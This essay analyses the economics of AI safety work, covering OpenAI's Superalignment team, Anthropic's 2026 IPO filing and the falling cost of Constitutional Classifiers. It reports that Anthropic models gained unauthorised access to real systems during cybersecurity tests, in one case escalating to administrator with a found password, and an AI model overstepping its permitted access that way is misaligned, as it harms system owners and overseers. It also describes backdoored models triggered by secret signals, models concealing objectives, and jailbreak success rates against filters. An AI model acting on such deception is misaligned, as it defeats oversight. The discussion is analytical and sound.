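OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of long-term alignment research losing out to other work in the competition for resources. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to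 doing it. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

All of this happened while OpenAI's sales were growing quickly. The team lacked computing power, which products and new models also needed. A safety team can lose resources in a boom because other uses for them are worth more.

The list may also make the decline look worse than it was. A researcher who moves to a product team can keep doing safety work, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many people do such work. It kept its Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and in late 2025 it advertised for a new leader at $555,000 a year plus shares. Customers notice the Model Behavior team's work in every conversation, and OpenAI moved that team closer to the product. It disbanded the Superalignment team, whose work customers weren't asking for.

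People have continued to leave in 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI the same incentives that had led Facebook to put users' attention ahead of their interests. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see users' conversations. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. In response, OpenAI pointed to the limits in the agreement.

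At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team, left in February and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked Sharma but noted that the job did not cover all of the company's safeguards. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November, when Anthropic had become a public company, it was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. These departures are evidence of disagreement over priorities, but they don't show whether either company was spending less on safety.

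### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus should be the best public evidence on whether customers pay for its safety work, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But it doesn't settle what share of revenue comes from businesses. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. This is a different measure from PitchBook's June estimate, which put business customers at 80%. Usage-based sales are billed by the token instead of by subscription, so they can include sales to an independent programmer and exclude sales to a company that buys only seats.

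The filing's counts of large customers, for the 12 months to 30 September 2026, give a minimum:

| Revenue from each customer | Customers | Minimum revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10m or more | About 250 | $2.5bn |
| $1m to $10m | About 1,650 | $1.65bn |
| $100,000 to $1m | About 10,000 | $1bn |
| Total | About 11,900 | $5.15bn |

Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, counting the third-quarter figure that Mowshowitz cites. The guaranteed minimum is less than a sixth of that, but the true share must be much higher because many customers spend far more than the bottom of their band. Not all of these customers are businesses, since the count includes "prosumers", individuals who use Claude heavily, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). PitchBook's 80% therefore remains an outside estimate, though a plausible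 one.

### Safety as a selling point and a risk

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. In the filing, the company also says it believes leading developers "must invest in safety and alignment" so that AI spreads responsibly. This links safety to the growth of the whole market, but the company does not claim that any particular team wins a given sale.

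Anthropic also lists ways its safeguards could drive customers away. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that buyers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the Pentagon dispute. Mowshowitz notes that the filing also discusses the data retention rule for Fable. Press accounts don't estimate how much revenue safety has won or lost.

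The listed risks include several that bear directly on safety work:

- Anthropic's models may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.
- Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
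- People may be unable to review the work of autonomous systems as fast as the systems do it.
- A catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, worries most about the first of these, because Anthropic also says its success depends on having the best models. Investors may want it to release them sooner. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, likewise describes growing pressure from shareholders as a test of the company's commitments.

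However, outside shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most public companies. Anthropic says its seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company's trust elects most of the directors. If shareholders disliked the research budget, they could sell and push the price down, but they couldn't vote the founders out. This arrangement protects safety research only as long as the founders and the trust want to protect it.

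### No separate figure for safety spending

For the first half of 2026, Franzen reports expenses of $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Safety researchers' pay would fall under personnel, and the computing power for experiments and misuse filters would fall under computing and infrastructure. An outsider can't separate either from the rest, and press coverage of the filing gives no total for safety.

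The claim that customers protect safety spending is hard for outsiders to check. If Anthropic replaced half its long-horizon alignment researchers with salespeople next year, its total costs might barely change.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results, and that the prospectus treats harm to the public mainly as a risk to Anthropic. Chakravorti proposes a separate statement of the risks to everyone else. The safety budget would fit naturally in that statement, although it also measures effort rather than results.

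### Which costs Anthropic could cut

Computing is Anthropic's largest cost and the hardest to reduce. The company's seven main computing contracts total $630 billion, and it can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Customers who pay by the token can cut their spending much faster.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 had been 20% lower and it couldn't have reduced its computing bill at all. Revenue would have fallen by about $3.3 billion. The company's other operating expenses were about $8 billion:

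Cut needed to keep the same operating result = $3.3bn ÷ $8bn ≈ 41%

A fairly ordinary fall in sales could therefore put heavy pressure on salaries, including those of safety researchers. Anthropic could instead draw on its cash and short-term investments, which Rijo reports were almost $132 billion at the end of June. That could cover a gap of this size for many years, but Anthropic may need the money for its computing contracts.

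A slump could also help safety researchers by freeing up chips. Superalignment's researchers complained of a shortage because customers and new models were competing for the same chips. Mills reports Anthropic's warning that it might end up paying for computing capacity it doesn't need. If customers left, experiments on the idle chips would cost little more than electricity and the researchers' time, because the chips would already be paid for. A company could take advantage of this only if it had kept its safety researchers.

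### A misuse filter that became almost 30 times cheaper

Anthropic has published more useful cost figures for misuse filtering than for any other safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first filters of that name, which it trained on artificial examples. Researchers wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and an AI model used it to generate the examples. One filter screened each request, and another screened the answer as it was being written.

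In Anthropic's tests, adding filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. But the filters also increased the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the later system, which screens traffic in two stages. First, a linear probe checks every exchange. This very simple program looks for signs of trouble in the numbers the model computes while writing an answer. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, a stronger filter that Anthropic adapted from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model.

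The new system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. If that means the 2025 filters, the extra cost of filtering is now:

23.7% × 3.5% ≈ 0.8% of the cost of running the model

| | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 0.8% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% of requests |
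| Cost to a developer that spends $500m a year running its models | $118.5m | About $4m |
| Revenue that must depend on the filters, at a 50% margin | $237m | About $8m |

The last two rows use the hypothetical developer with $1,000 million in annual revenue and a 50% margin. With the 2025 filters, nearly a quarter of its revenue would have to depend on misuse filtering before the spending paid for itself. With the 2026 filters, revenue from a few medium-sized customers would be enough. A recession wouldn't change these results much, because the cost of filtering falls when customers send fewer requests.

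The lower refusal rate also weakens the commercial case for loosening the filter. The researchers lowered the rate without weakening protection. Testers found no single way past the new system that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Cheap filters also reduce the amount of spending that customer demand protects. Customers who insisted on filtering would once have protected up to $118.5 million of this developer's annual spending, and now they protect about $4 million. The safeguard is more secure, but managers who measured the company's commitment to safety by its budget would see a drop of more than $114 million, and they could spend that money on something else.

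### Whether product safeguards carry alignment research with them

The hypothetical developer's customers don't need its $100 million research team to use today's products. Defenders of such teams reply that safeguards and long-horizon alignment research share so many people, tools and findings that demand for safeguards helps fund the research.

The probes are a good example. In 2024, Anthropic's alignment researchers trained models to behave normally until a secret signal triggered misbehavior, and found that linear probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave. The work concerned AI systems that hide their intentions, a danger customers weren't complaining about. Less than two years later, the same kind of probe was making a commercial misuse filter affordable.

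An older case had far larger commercial effects. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

Assurance work done for customers can also inform safety research. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator and then collected more credentials. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Business customers and alignment researchers still need to know why an agent goes beyond what its operators intended, and the logs and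 monitoring tools that customers pay for can help them find out.

Misuse filtering and alignment research overlap only partly. A misuse filter checks for dangerous requests or answers, while an alignment researcher also has to consider a model that gives acceptable answers only while it is being watched. If Anthropic is right that its models are getting better at concealment, customers will be least able to notice the most worrying failures, and so least likely to pay to prevent them.

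Shared staff can also make research easier to cut. When the people who study future models know how to build filters, a manager under pressure can move them to the filter team without dismissing anyone or announcing a closure. OpenAI described the end of its Superalignment team as closer integration with the rest of its research. Outsiders can't tell from such a statement whether alignment research is spreading through the company or its researchers now work on the next product.

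The returns are also slow and hard to keep from competitors. ChatGPT appeared five years after the backflip experiment, and because the researchers had published their method, every competitor could use it. A developer that waited for others to do the research could have had most of the benefit without paying for it.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's research team had invented the cheaper filter. The saving of about $114 million a year would more than cover the team's $100 million budget, provided that the developer would otherwise have kept running the expensive version. That would strongly support having funded the team. But the developer would keep the saving even if it closed the team the next day, so the argument for next year's budget depends on discoveries that nobody can yet show to a customer or a finance director.
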